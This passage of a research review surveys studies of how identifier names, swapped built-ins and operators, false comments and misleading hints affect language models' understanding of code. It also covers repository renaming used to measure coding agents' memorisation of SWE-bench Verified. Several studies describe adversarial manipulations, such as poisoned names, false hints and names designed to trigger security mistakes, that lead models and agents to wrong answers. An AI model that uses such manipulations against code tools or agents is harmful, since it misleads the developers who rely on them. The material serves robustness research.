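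Writing out the steps seems to make names matter less, at least for some models. With anonymous names, DeepSeek V3 lost 16 points on LiveCodeBench in a study that required it to answer directly. In *When Names Disappear*, it simulated the program first and lost less than one point. For GPT-4o, the difference between the two losses was small (9.6 points against 7.4). The two studies also used different selections of problems.

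The clearest results for reasoning models come from a test in *CodeCrash* that combined anonymous names with needlessly complicated conditions and code that never runs. These changes lowered the scores of the 17 ordinary models by 14 points on average, but those of o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B by at most 1.75. The reasoning models generated more reasoning tokens to reach these scores. DeepSeek-R1's average on LiveCodeBench, for example, rose from 906 to 1,618. *CodeCrash* doesn't report the effect of renaming alone on these models, but it is unlikely to be much larger than the effect of all the changes together.

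Results from one newer model, GPT-5.2, seem to contradict this. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) replaced the names in the CRUXEval programs with common names from 50 popular Python projects, which looked normal but had nothing to do with the code. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 75.8%, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed (99.2% to 98.4%) and GPT-5 Nano's fell from 97.2% to 93.9%.

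That result is weak evidence of a heavy dependence on names, because almost any departure from the published test had a similar effect. When Spiess and colleagues left the code alone and changed the inputs, GPT-5.2 scored 79.6%. When they rearranged the code and kept the names, it scored 76.4%. Even with the original code and inputs, a new prompt telling the model to watch for data types and errors lowered its score to 76.2%. Memorisation of the benchmark probably explains a good deal of the 99% score. The study used the default settings for GPT-5.2, and the model might do better if it were set to reason for longer.

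Renaming also has little effect on the stronger models in translation between programming languages. Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, asked seven models to translate programs into Python after disguising them with one of five methods, two of which were renaming. The averages over all five methods were:

| | Original code | Disguised code |
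|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92.9 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 88.3 | 90.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 76.5 | 73.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 71.8 | 59.6 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 57.1 | 48.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B | 53.9 | 67.2 |
| CodeLlama-70B | 16.8 | 15.2 |

DeepSeek-R1's 13-point gain more likely comes from the set-up than from any benefit of bad names, because Wen and colleagues capped each answer at 2,500 tokens, which is tight for a model that reasons at length. In Shen and colleagues' Face/Off experiments, anonymous names also made little difference to code completion, where a model continues an unfinished program. One model did better with them.

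For short, self-contained functions, the drop shrinks in most of the stronger and reasoning models. Some of that may be a ceiling effect, because a model that scores 99% on easy functions could still have a weakness that would show on harder ones. None of these newer studies repeats the test of summarizing whole classes, where the largest drops occurred. The closest test is code search, in which a model has to find the function that fits a description. On *CLARC* (2026), a benchmark for searching C and C++ code, every model did much worse with neutral names, and worse again with random ones. The neutral names still showed whether something was a variable or a function, which may explain why they did less damage. Names are legitimate evidence when searching for code by its purpose, so these results are more a warning to people who run search tools on badly named code than a sign of faulty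 reading.

### What a single score hides

A drop in scores after renaming can also come from the way researchers grade the answers. *ALIAS* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on writing specifications in TLA+, a formal language for describing how systems behave. One grader depended on particular names in the specification, and the other checked its behaviour. Both graded the same 90 tasks. Under the name-based grader, renaming changed 15 tasks from pass to fail and 2 from fail to pass, a net loss of 13. Under the behaviour-based grader, it changed 9 from pass to fail and 3 from fail to pass. That net loss of 6 is less than half as large and could be chance.

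Renaming can fix some answers while breaking others, so a small net change in accuracy can hide many changed answers. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026) tested two small code models on writing assertions, which are checkable statements about how a hardware design behaves. Neutral names lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B by one point and raised that of DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite by almost ten. But they also broke 10% of the answers Qwen had previously gotten right and 20% of those DeepSeek had. The original names had presumably helped the models with some answers and misled them on others.

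Even that is not all due to names. Adding redundant parentheses to the same designs broke 22% and 27% of the correct answers, although this change removes no everyday meaning. A renaming experiment needs a harmless change like this for comparison, to show how much of the damage is just a reaction to unfamiliar text.

A drop in Pass@1 doesn't show whether the model lost a useful cue or followed a false one, because the metric counts all wrong answers alike. In *When Names Disappear*, GPT-4o's score on ClassEval fell 6.4 points with anonymous names and 5.5 with misleading ones, but the scores don't show whether any of its wrong answers were the ones the misleading names suggested.

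## Experiments in which the name contradicts the code

To find out whether a model follows a false name or is only confused by it, researchers need a task in which the name suggests one answer and the code another. They have created such tasks by giving familiar functions and operators new meanings, borrowing names from unrelated programs, and adding false comments.

### Swapping two built-in functions

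Python lets a program reassign the names of its built-in functions. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, used this to give well-known names the wrong meaning:

```python
len, print = print, len

def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
```

After the first line, `len` prints and `print` measures length. The correct completion is therefore `len(print(x))`, not the usual `print(len(x))`. The researchers took 1,000 functions from public repositories and put a swap like this one above each. They compared the probabilities a model gave to the original function body and to a version with the two names exchanged to match the swap.

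The models always preferred the wrong body. In three families of text models (OPT, GPT-3 and InstructGPT), the larger models generally preferred it more strongly, a pattern known as inverse scaling. Size made little difference in the CodeGen family, which was trained on code. OpenAI's Codex seemed to improve with size, but there were only two Codex models to compare. Inverse scaling probably occurs because larger models have learned more precisely what code usually looks like, and the usual code is wrong in this test.

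The team couldn't get these probabilities from chat models, so it showed them both versions of a program and asked which was correct. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose correctly less than 4% of the time, and two early Claude models 10–18%. Guessing would have given 50%, so the models were following the usual meanings of the names. Hints over several rounds of conversation didn't help GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in a few manual trials.

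Miceli-Barone and colleagues concluded that language models lack a deep understanding of code, which is a lot to infer from such an odd task. Programs sometimes redefine built-ins, but hardly anyone would swap `len` and `print`, and the team didn't test how many human programmers would overlook the swap in the first line.

### Swapped operators and later models

The closest test on later models swaps operators instead of functions. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave eleven models short programs in a simplified version of C, along with formal rules for what each symbol does. One set of rules swapped familiar meanings, so that `+` subtracted and `<` meant "greater than". Another assigned the usual operations to letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which rarely appear in training data. Variable names were random strings,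 so they gave no hints. The table shows how often, in percent, some of the models correctly predicted the final value of every variable, with the rules in one of two notations.

| | Usual meanings | Swapped meanings | Unfamiliar symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, step by step | 78 | 2 | 38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, step by step | 75 | 3 | 56 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 93 | 21 | 72 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 71 | 82 |
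| o3-mini | 100 | 41 | 84 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 | 79 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 97 | 94 |

Most of the models could match nearly every rule to a plain description of it, even when the rules were swapped. But they had trouble applying the rules, particularly when a symbol already had a different meaning for them. Unfamiliar letters hurt performance less in all but one row, presumably because they had no earlier meaning to interfere.

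Most models still had the 2023 weakness two years later. The best had largely overcome it on short programs, but not on long ones. On computer-generated programs with a median length of 794 lines, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69% with the usual meanings and 26% with swapped ones. Scores can also depend on how the rules are written. In the second notation, QwQ scored only 7% on the short programs with swapped meanings, while Gemini still scored 98%. None of these models is from 2026, so we can't tell from these results how today's best models would do.

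It is also unclear whether a false meaning is worse than an unfamiliar one. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) reports a similar test in which median accuracy on human-written programs fell by 19 points with swapped meanings and by 32 with unfamiliar symbols. Using a larger model does not reliably solve the problem either. In *Code over Words*, Xu, Yin and colleagues found that larger models could do worse than smaller ones in a game whose written rules contradict everyday knowledge, for example by making lava safe.

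### Names borrowed from another program

Unlike operators and built-ins, most identifiers don't have the same meaning across millions of programs, so there is less reason to expect a model to follow the name over the code. Shen and colleagues tested these ordinary names with Face/Off, published in September 2026. Besides the original and anonymous names, they used names similar in meaning to the originals and names from a randomly chosen donor program. They replaced function names with function names, parameters with parameters, and so on, in order of appearance.

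They used four tasks. For the first three, the code came from CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions with their documentation:

- **Matching:** decide whether a description fits a function.
- **Search:** find the function that fits a description.
- **Summarization:** describe a function in one sentence.
- **Completion:** finish a partly written function, without seeing the description of the problem.

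The table gives the percentage of correct answers for matching and Pass@1 for completion.

| | Original | Similar | Anonymous | Donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Matching** | | | | |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 78.3 | 71.5 | 67.6 | 57.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.0 | 91.8 | 87.6 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 90.5 | 86.6 | 85.3 | 73.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.3 | 84.7 | 79.7 | 67.9 |
| **Completion** | | | | |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 66.9 | 61.4 | 65.4 | 55.5 |
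| Llama 3 70B | 62.2 | 52.3 | 58.3 | 40.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 86.2 | 83.1 | 89.4 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.2 | 76.4 | 83.9 | 73.2 |

Donor names gave the lowest score in every row. (The two middle matching scores for GPT-3.5-turbo may be the wrong way round, because the paper gives 71.5% for anonymous names in two other places.)

Face/Off is a 2026 paper, but all four of its models date from 2024 and none is a reasoning model. It shows how strongly names could mislead models of that generation, and the effect may well be smaller in current ones.

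The matching scores also make the models look worse than they were. Most of the drop came from models rejecting true descriptions. GPT-4o-mini accepted 77% of them with the original names but only 39% with donor names. If a function that sorts a list is called `parse_date`, a careful reviewer might also say that "sorts a list" doesn't match, because the name clearly contradicts the code.

Completion has a similar ambiguity, because an unfinished function doesn't yet have a behaviour for its name to contradict. One of the functions was meant to compute the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of numbers from their mean. Under donor names it was called `even_odd_count`, and its first line stored the mean in a variable called `even_count`. GPT-3.5-turbo went on to count the even and odd numbers and return the difference. This fails the tests, but a programmer might equally have decided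 that the first line was the mistake.

For search, the researchers used three models that turn code and text into vectors and rank functions by similarity. A model that always ranked the right function first would score 100, and one that always ranked it second would score 50. The models scored 91–94 with the original names, 72–80 with anonymous names and 37–47 with donor names. GraphCodeBERT, which also receives information about how data moves through the program, did better than the otherwise similar CodeBERT but fell from 94 with the original names to 46 with donor names.

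The summaries also scored lower with donor names, but the score was a crude measure, based on the words a summary shared, in order, with a human reference. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 15.0 both on intact code with anonymous names and on the original code with its tokens in random order, which destroys the program but keeps its vocabulary. Much of a summary's score can evidently come from mentioning the right topic.

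### Choosing between the true and the borrowed description

Shen and colleagues' best evidence comes from a version of the matching task that avoids most of these problems. They showed a model the code with two descriptions, one of the actual function and one of the donor, and asked which was right. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

| | Original | Anonymous | Donor |
|---|---|---|---|
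| GPT-3.5-turbo | 92.84 | 81.35 | 52.39 |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.63 | 98.63 | 73.27 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 98.98 | 98.63 | 78.66 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.98 | 98.98 | 76.11 |

Three of the four models did almost as well with anonymous names as with the original ones, so the rest of the code was enough for them to identify the right description. When the names pointed to the donor, the same three models chose the donor's description 21–27% of the time. The names clearly pushed their answers toward the donor, and unusual-looking text can't explain this, because `func0` and `var0` look at least as unusual and did almost no harm.

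GPT-3.5-turbo was probably not guessing on every function, even though its 52% is close to what guessing would produce, since it had been right 81% of the time without informative names. In a large share of cases, it seems to have answered according to the donor name rather than the code.

The summaries shifted in the same direction, but less. With donor names, they resembled the donor's description more than a random one, but they still resembled the correct description most. The models usually mixed information from the names and the code.

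The donor names, all from one other program, replaced nearly every name the snippet defined. Names in real code are rarely wrong so consistently. Shen and colleagues call this a stress test and don't estimate how often names mislead models in ordinary projects.

### Which names matter most

Shen and colleagues replaced one identifier at a time and scored the resulting summaries. The average score was 16.8 after replacing a function name, 18.5 for a parameter and 19.0 for a local variable. The number of changed tokens can't explain this order, because the function name appeared only about once per snippet and parameters about three times. A function name usually describes the whole function's purpose, which a summary must also describe. Parameters also mattered more than local variables to the human programmers in Avidan and Feitelson's study, although the difference in Shen and colleagues'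 scores is small.

Names defined outside the snippet needed a different method, since renaming them would normally break the program. The researchers added a line that gives the outside function a second name. In the earlier example, the code would contain

```python
func1 = add_tax
```

and then call `func1(total)`. The program still works and the original name is still visible, but only once and away from where the function is used. As a control, they added a similar piece of code that does nothing.

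Compared with that control, moving the outside names lowered matching accuracy in all four models by two to four points beyond the effect of anonymous local names. This probably understates how much models rely on such names, because a model could still find the original name in the added line. The control was necessary because adding the useless code to the original programs lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's matching accuracy by 14 points, although it lowered the other models' accuracy by less than one.

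### When the answer is visible in the code

All four main tasks concern what code is for, and names are normally good evidence of that. Shen and colleagues therefore added a task in which the name shouldn't be needed. They asked three models for the type of a variable, and chose only variables whose type was clear from the nearby code. For example, `user_count = []` makes the variable a list, even though its name suggests a number.

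The test used 317 variables from 217 projects. Each variable kept its name, got an anonymous one, or got a name that suggested a different type.

| Correct answers (%) | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original name | 90.5 | 82.6 | 90.2 |
| Anonymous name | 88.3 | 79.5 | 90.2 |
| Misleading name | 89.0 | 84.9 | 87.4 |

No scores differed significantly from those with the original names. The only statistically significant result was that GPT-4o-mini scored 5.4 points higher with misleading names than with anonymous ones, the opposite of what one would expect if misleading names hurt performance.

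This suggests that models can disregard a false name when the code gives a simple answer. But the researchers changed only one name per program here, while in the main tasks they changed nearly all of them, which may explain part of the contrast. Many of the variables also had simple types that the models almost always got right, so a false name could have little effect.

### False comments and hints

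In *CodeCrash*, Lam and colleagues left the names unchanged and added false text to the code. They inserted comments that misdescribe individual lines, print statements with similar false messages, or a plausible but wrong hint about what the program does or returns, then tested how well models predicted the program's output. The table shows the average change in points for 17 models that answered without written reasoning, and includes anonymous names for comparison.

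| | CRUXEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous names | −2.4 | −8.2 |
| False comments | −12.0 | −16.0 |
| False print statements | −12.3 | −15.0 |
| False hints | −7.1 | −17.8 |

False text did more damage than removing the meaning of the names. Print statements were about as harmful as comments, although printed messages don't normally explain a program's code. The models seem to have treated the text as evidence wherever it appeared.

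Models lost a smaller share of their original score when they wrote out the steps. The average loss fell from 20% to 6% with false hints and from 24% to 15% with false comments. With print statements it fell only from 24% to 20%, because models often worked the messages into their reasoning. Lam and colleagues also report overall losses of 23.2% without written steps and 13.8% with them, but half the weight of those averages comes from programs with anonymous names, complicated conditions and useless code rather than from misleading text.

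Telling the models to ignore comments made little difference unless the models also reasoned step by step in writing. On LiveCodeBench, false comments lowered DeepSeek V3's score with step-by-step reasoning from 92% to 70%, and the instruction raised it to 82%. When the model answered directly, the instruction raised its score only from 40% to 42%.

The reasoning models handled comments and print statements fairly well, but hints badly misled o3-mini. On LiveCodeBench, it lost 20 points at its low reasoning setting and 28 at its high one, perhaps because it spent the extra reasoning trying to reconcile the hint with the code. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B lost about one point or less, but their reasoning was two to three times as long as usual. QwQ-32B got stuck in a loop in four of 479 tasks. In a case that the researchers examined closely, it worked out the correct output early on, then doubted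 it because of the hint and ended by repeating "Hmm" thousands of times.

These numbers show that false text can mislead a model even when the code fully determines the answer. They don't measure the effect of misleading names, because a name only suggests what a comment states explicitly.

### Why describing code is more vulnerable than running it

*When Names Disappear* found that misleading names lowered models' accuracy in predicting program outputs by only 3.6 points on average when the models simulated the programs step by step. In Face/Off's matching task, donor names lowered scores by 17–23 points. The comparison is rough because the models and programs were different, but there is good reason to expect such a gap.

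The earlier function `highest_price` actually adds up the prices. To predict its output for 3, 5 and 4, a model has to work through the line `highest = highest + price`, which gives 3, then 8, then 12. The word "highest" only marks where the running total is stored. If the model does the calculation, the name is unlikely to affect the result.

A model can describe a function without doing that calculation. It can write "returns the highest price" after reading the first line, and the sentence will sound plausible. Someone also has to infer the function's purpose, because it isn't written in the operations, and a name can serve as a ready-made answer in the same kind of words that a description uses.

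This protection depends on the model doing the calculation. *CodeCrash* found that false hints reduced accuracy much more when models answered directly than when they wrote out the steps. A model that answers directly has to estimate the result, and a false hint can easily shift that estimate.

Step-by-step reasoning also helps less when the misleading word is part of the calculation. A model can work out `highest + price` without using the meaning of "highest", but it must apply the new meaning of a swapped `+` every time the operator appears. In the test by Thimmaiah and colleagues, written steps raised Llama 3.3's score from 29% to 75% when operators had their usual meanings. With swapped meanings, it scored 4% without the steps and 3% with them. The same problem can arise with a call to a misleadingly named function, because the model needs to know what the function does to continue.

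A 2025 study found that models also misread familiar code patterns in ways that names do not explain.

### Wrong names beside correct explanations

A model can also interpret code correctly and still keep a wrong name in it. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Luis Guzmán Lorenzo tested this in March and April 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6, a much newer model than those in Face/Off. The main test program was a JavaScript simulation that arranges a network of points using a force that pushes them apart. Guzmán Lorenzo renamed this force from `repulsion` to `attraction`, and the factor that slows the points down from `damping` to `amplification`.

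When the code was readable, the model identified and corrected the wrong names, for example by checking the signs in the formulas. Guzmán Lorenzo then ran the program through an obfuscator, a tool that scrambles the order of execution and moves names into an encoded table. When asked to turn the result back into readable code, the model decoded the table and restored the false names in all eight standard runs. In 15 of the 17 runs where a false name survived, the model also described the operation correctly, for instance with a comment about the strength of the repulsion beside the name `attraction`.

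Guzmán Lorenzo tried to change this with different prompts. The table shows how many runs still had the wrong name in the code. The last three rows come from a separate experiment.

| Prompt | `attraction` | `amplification` |
|---|---|---|
| Deobfuscate this | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Deobfuscate and verify the names | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Verify that each name matches the mathematics | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
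| The names may be adversarial, so cross-check them | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Deobfuscate | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Rewrite with correct names | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Write a fresh implementation from scratch | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The paper summarizes the first four rows as verification prompts failing in 12 of 12 runs, but three of those runs used the plain prompt, so only nine included an instruction to verify or cross-check. All nine failed, even though the model spent longer on these prompts. Asking for a fresh implementation worked much better, and the new programs kept the parts of the algorithm that Guzmán Lorenzo checked.

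The results were similar for a second program, which finds the shortest path across a grid. The model kept the false names in all five standard runs and corrected them in all five fresh implementations.

The model sometimes kept a false name even when it was implausible. When Guzmán Lorenzo replaced `repulsion` with `combustion` and gave the other settings unrelated names too, the model kept `combustion` in all five runs. But when all the replacements came from engineering, it corrected them every time. Guzmán Lorenzo suspects that the model detects when a whole set of names belongs to a different field. This is still a guess, because names from finance gave mixed results.

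Keeping the names may not have been a mistake. Deobfuscation normally means recovering the original program, and the decoded table is the best evidence of the names its author used. A faithful reconstruction should arguably include even the bad ones. That would also explain why a request for new code had such a different effect. This defence is weaker for the prompts that explicitly asked the model to check the names, because it should at least have pointed out the conflict clearly. A wrong name left in the code can mislead the next reader, even if a comment beside it is correct.

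The evidence is limited in other ways. One person designed the programs, ran the tests and scored the results, and knew which names were false when judging whether the comments were correct. The tests used only two programs, and nearly all the runs used one model. The finding that Opus corrects names in readable code is based on single exploratory runs, and a small follow-up casts some doubt on it. Guzmán Lorenzo gave reconstructed, readable code with false names and correct comments to a fresh copy of the model and asked it to verify each name. It flagged the problem in two of three runs but never fully corrected the code.

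## Renaming a whole repository under a coding agent

In the experiments so far, a model had to answer from the piece of code it was shown. A coding agent is a language model that works on a repository by issuing commands and by reading and editing files, so it can find out more. If every name in the repository were changed, the agent might only need to do some extra reading, but it also uses the names of folders, files and classes to find the right place among thousands of functions. If the project is famous, the agent may have memorized those names.

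### A benchmark that models partly remember

Most of these studies use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is built around a real issue that the project's developers later fixed. The agent gets the issue description and the code from before the fix, and it succeeds if its own fix passes tests it can't see.

The issues and their fixes are public, so a model may have seen them in training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives this as one of two reasons for abandoning the benchmark, which the company had released in 2024. Every frontier model OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or details of the task description for at least some tasks. The other reason is that many tests reject correct solutions. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's models had not solved reliably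 and found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

Some of those faults concern names. In one task, the hidden tests import a function named `get_annotation`. That name does not appear in the issue, so a correct fix that names the function differently fails. Another task requires a parameter named `edit_only`, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it remembered this parameter from a particular version of Django. In tasks like these, whether an agent passes can depend on whether it remembers a name.

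OpenAI also had GPT-5 question other models about the tasks. For one task, Claude Opus 4.5 gave the path of the file that the fix changed, the name of the method and the exact text of a comment. These are selected examples, and GPT-5 had up to 15 turns to elicit them, so they don't show how common such memorization is.

Chen and colleagues tried to measure memorisation before their renaming experiment. They showed each issue to a model piece by piece, without giving it access to the repository, and human experts judged whether its answers contained specific details not yet in the prompt. Every model showed clear signs of memorisation on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled part of the actual fix or its tests on more than 18%. The 65% includes cases where a model named only the right file or function, which it might do from general knowledge of Django.

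Comparisons with other projects support the same conclusion. Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025), in *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, gave two Claude models only the text of an issue and asked which files needed changing. The models named all the right files for 63–65% of SWE-bench Verified tasks but only 12% of issues from five other popular Python projects. This gap probably exists partly because fixes in the other projects involved more files. When one correct file was enough, the gap was still large, at 71–73% against 43–45%. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) reports up to 76% accuracy on a similar test, against at most 53% for projects outside the benchmark.

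### Translating names in both directions

Chen and colleagues' framework, SchrodingerRepo (September 2026), disguises a repository at the moment an agent starts to work on it. It makes four kinds of change, which the researchers tested separately and together:

1. **Issue text.** One language model rewords the issue, and another checks that no requirement has gone missing.
2. **Names.** A translator replaces the project's own names for folders, files, classes, functions and module-level variables.
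3. **Order.** Functions and classes appear in a different order within a file.
4. **Code.** The lines near the bug become different code that does the same thing, with the bug still in it.

The translator splits each name into words and replaces each word consistently, so `QuerySet` becomes `LedgerSuite` and "Query" becomes "Ledger" in other names too. It keeps the original capitalization and underscores, and doesn't change names from Python or outside libraries. It also works in both directions, so if the agent searches for `LedgerSuite`, the translator searches the real files for `QuerySet` and changes the names in the results before the agent sees them. It translates the issue text and error messages in the same way.

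The files on disk keep their original names, so this renaming can't break the program, but a mistranslated command could still confuse the agent. To reduce that risk, the translator leaves the commands themselves unchanged and converts back only names it has already shown the agent. For the reordered and rewritten code, Chen and colleagues ran the project's tests. Tests that had passed still had to pass, and the tests for the bug still had to fail, because a pass would mean the change had fixed the bug. Human reviewers also compared 100 random tasks with their originals for each kind of change.

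All models used mini-swe-agent, a simple program that lets a model run shell commands, and could take up to 250 actions per task. The researchers disguised each task in three ways and averaged the results.

### What the new names cost

The table gives Pass@1 in percent.

| | Original | Issue text | Names | Order | Code | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6 | 44.6 | 37.2 | 43.0 | 43.4 | 36.2 |
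| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 46.8 | 40.4 | 43.4 | 44.6 | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8 | 70.8 | 66.8 | 72.0 | 70.0 | 66.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7 | – | – | – | – | 42.3 |

Renaming alone lowered the scores by 7.4, 6.4 and 6.0 points, more than any other single change. But the comparison is biased towards renaming, which covered the whole repository, while reordering and rewriting were limited to the parts of the code that the known fix touches.

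Together, the four changes lowered scores by 6.0 to 14.4 points. Gemini's score fell the most, but Chen and colleagues ran that model only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorisation. Without its results on the other 200, we can't tell whether the changes had a larger effect on memorised tasks.

The effect on effort was much larger than the effect on success. These are averages per task before and after renaming:

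| | Actions | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 20.5 → 33.5 (+63%) | 178,000 → 468,000 (+162%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.3 → 14.9 (+33%) | 66,000 → 137,000 (+108%) |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 46.2 → 98.1 (+112%) | 1.0 million → 3.3 million (+218%) |

Token use grows faster than the number of actions because an agent normally resends the whole conversation to the model at every step, so late steps use the most tokens.

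With all four changes in place, more than 80% of the extra actions were exploration, which included moving around the repository, searching, reading, and running small experiments to see what the code does. The rest were editing and testing. GPT-5.4-mini mostly did more reading and searching, while DeepSeek relied more on experiments.

In one of the Django tasks, for example, the agent had to fix a bug in the methods Django generates for certain fields, such as `get_status_display()`. The generated method overwrote a method of the same name that the programmer had written. With the original names, the agent listed the repository, searched for `get_.*_display` in `django/db/models/` and found two files. It opened the right one, saw that Django installed the method without checking whether one already existed, and added the check. The run took 37 actions.

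In the disguised repository, the same file was `working_repository/storage_engine/object_models/entries/__init__.py`, and the generated method followed the pattern `render_%s_label`. The agent first listed the Python files and searched the source code and tests for anything related to display. After finding the right code, it inspected related code, tests and configuration files and reproduced the bug, apparently to check that the new names meant what it thought. It submitted the same patch after 217 actions. The limit was 250, so some of the lost points may come from agents that ran out of actions.

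Agents often find code by searching the repository for names that appear in the issue, which *Neurosymbolic Repo-level Code Localization* (2026) calls the keyword shortcut. Renaming alone doesn't block this shortcut, because the translator changes the issue and the code together. But the agent can no longer rely on what it knows about the project's layout, such as which folder contains Django's fields. Rewording the issue as well can remove some of the names in it, which may be why GPT-5.4-mini did almost five points worse with all four changes than with new names alone.

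Chen and colleagues suggest that agents that explore more are better protected, since DeepSeek took the most actions of the three fully tested models and lost the least. But Gemini took about as many actions as DeepSeek and lost more than any other model, although it was tested on a different set of tasks.

The researchers also asked two of the models 144 questions about three less famous repositories. New names lowered GPT-5.4-mini's average score from 70.4 to 66.4 out of 100. DeepSeek's score barely changed (73.0 to 72.5), but it took 41% more actions with the new names. Memorised fixes can't explain GPT-5.4-mini's loss, because the questions didn't require any fixes. Names are useful evidence of what code is for, so some loss would be reasonable even in a model that had never seen these projects.

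### Lost familiarity or harder tasks

Chen and colleagues tested whether disguising a repository makes it harder to work with even for a model that doesn't know the original. They gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 tasks that were newer than the model, so it couldn't have memorised the fixes. Its Pass@1 was 17.27% both with the original repositories and with all four changes. Actions rose by 8% and input tokens by 22%, compared with 76% and 255% on SWE-bench Verified.

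They conclude that renaming makes the code less familiar to the model but leaves the tasks as solvable as before. This reasoning is sound, because if the new names made bugs harder to fix in general, success should have fallen on new tasks too. The much smaller rise in effort on those tasks also supports the conclusion. Even among the new tasks, effort rose more in old and widely used projects, which a model is more likely to know from training.

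The evidence is thin, however. It comes from one small model, GPT-5.4-mini, which solved only 19 of the 110 tasks (17.27%). On SWE-bench Verified, it lost about a quarter of its successes. The same loss here would be four or five tasks, which chance could easily hide. The tasks it solved were probably the easiest, where names may matter least, and renaming couldn't lower its score on tasks it would have failed anyway. Chen and colleagues didn't run DeepSeek on the new tasks, though its higher success rate on SWE-bench Verified suggests it would have given a more sensitive test. They also didn't test renaming alone.

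The replacement names are also real words with meanings of their own, a problem Chen and colleagues don't list among the limits of their study. `QuerySet` is a good name for a class that represents database queries, but its replacement, `LedgerSuite`, sounds like accounting software. Even a developer who had never heard of Django would find `LedgerSuite` less helpful than `QuerySet`, and might be misled by it. Other replacements are fairer, such as `storage_engine` for `db`. The drop of 6 to 7 points after renaming therefore combines the effects of lost familiarity, lost information and false cues.

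The unchanged score on the new tasks is evidence against false cues as the main cause, but it rests on the same 19 successes. A clearer test would compare the same tasks with anonymous names and with close synonyms. The choice of new names can matter a great deal. In *NameTrap* (2026), coding agents made security mistakes at an average rate of 6.6% with neutral new names, 11.8% with random ones and 31.1% with names designed to mislead.

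### Other studies of altered repositories

*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly how far a model's knowledge of a library depends on its names. Models from seven families had to update a project from version 1 to version 2 of Pydantic, a popular Python library for checking data, without seeing any files. Nearly all attempts passed the same 53 of 79 tests, evidently from memory. The researchers then renamed the library and its parts, so that `pydantic` became `valirex` and `BaseModel` became `RexBase`. After the renaming, 66 of 70 attempts passed the same 24 tests.

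A drop was inevitable because the models couldn't look up how `valirex` works. They all passed the same tests, which is less remarkable than it sounds because those tests mostly cover ordinary application code that requires little knowledge of the library.

A second experiment is more informative because it supplied the new names. Mohammadi and colleagues renamed 5, 10 or 19 of the library's symbols and checked which names the models used.

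| Symbols renamed | New name used consistently | Old and new names mixed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30% | 8% |
| 10 | 18% | 35% |
| 19 | 18% | 39% |

Even with five changes, the models used the new name consistently less than a third of the time. With more changes, they also made up names that belonged to neither version. Memory can evidently keep a model from using the correct name as well as help the model find it. It is unclear whether agents with access to the files make the same mistake. In a harder version of the task, Claude Code succeeded in one of six runs with the original names and none of three with the new names. Codex succeeded in two of six runs with the original names and two of three with the new names.

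*RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a larger drop in agents' success after altering SWE-bench Verified in three ways. It renamed the file that needed fixing and placed similar-looking fakes nearby, routed the file's imports through a chain of four extra files, and moved constants into separate data files. The average success rate of eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, while the number of files they opened rose from 4.8 to 13.2. Each change hurt performance on its own. But unlike a translated name, a chain of extra files makes a repository more complicated for anyone, so this drop is weak evidence about memorisation.

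The same study gives a reason for caution about GPT 5.1's results in SchrodingerRepo. GPT 5.1 solved only 44.6% of the original tasks, while the older GPT-5 solved 65% with the same agent program. Chen and colleagues used default settings, which may have limited how much GPT 5.1 reasoned. With longer reasoning, it might depend less on familiar names, as some models did in the experiments on single programs.

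Two studies found smaller effects. *AgentXploit* (2026) renamed functions, classes and variables, removed comments and moved files in 20 repositories, and an agent's success at a security task fell only from 71.7% to 68.3%. *A Jagged Frontier* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested four models, including Claude Opus 4.5, in two agent programs. It ran each of 54 tasks 20 times with the original code and 20 times with versions altered by random harmless rewrites. The average loss was at most 6.7 points and was statistically significant in 6 of 16 combinations of model, program and benchmark.

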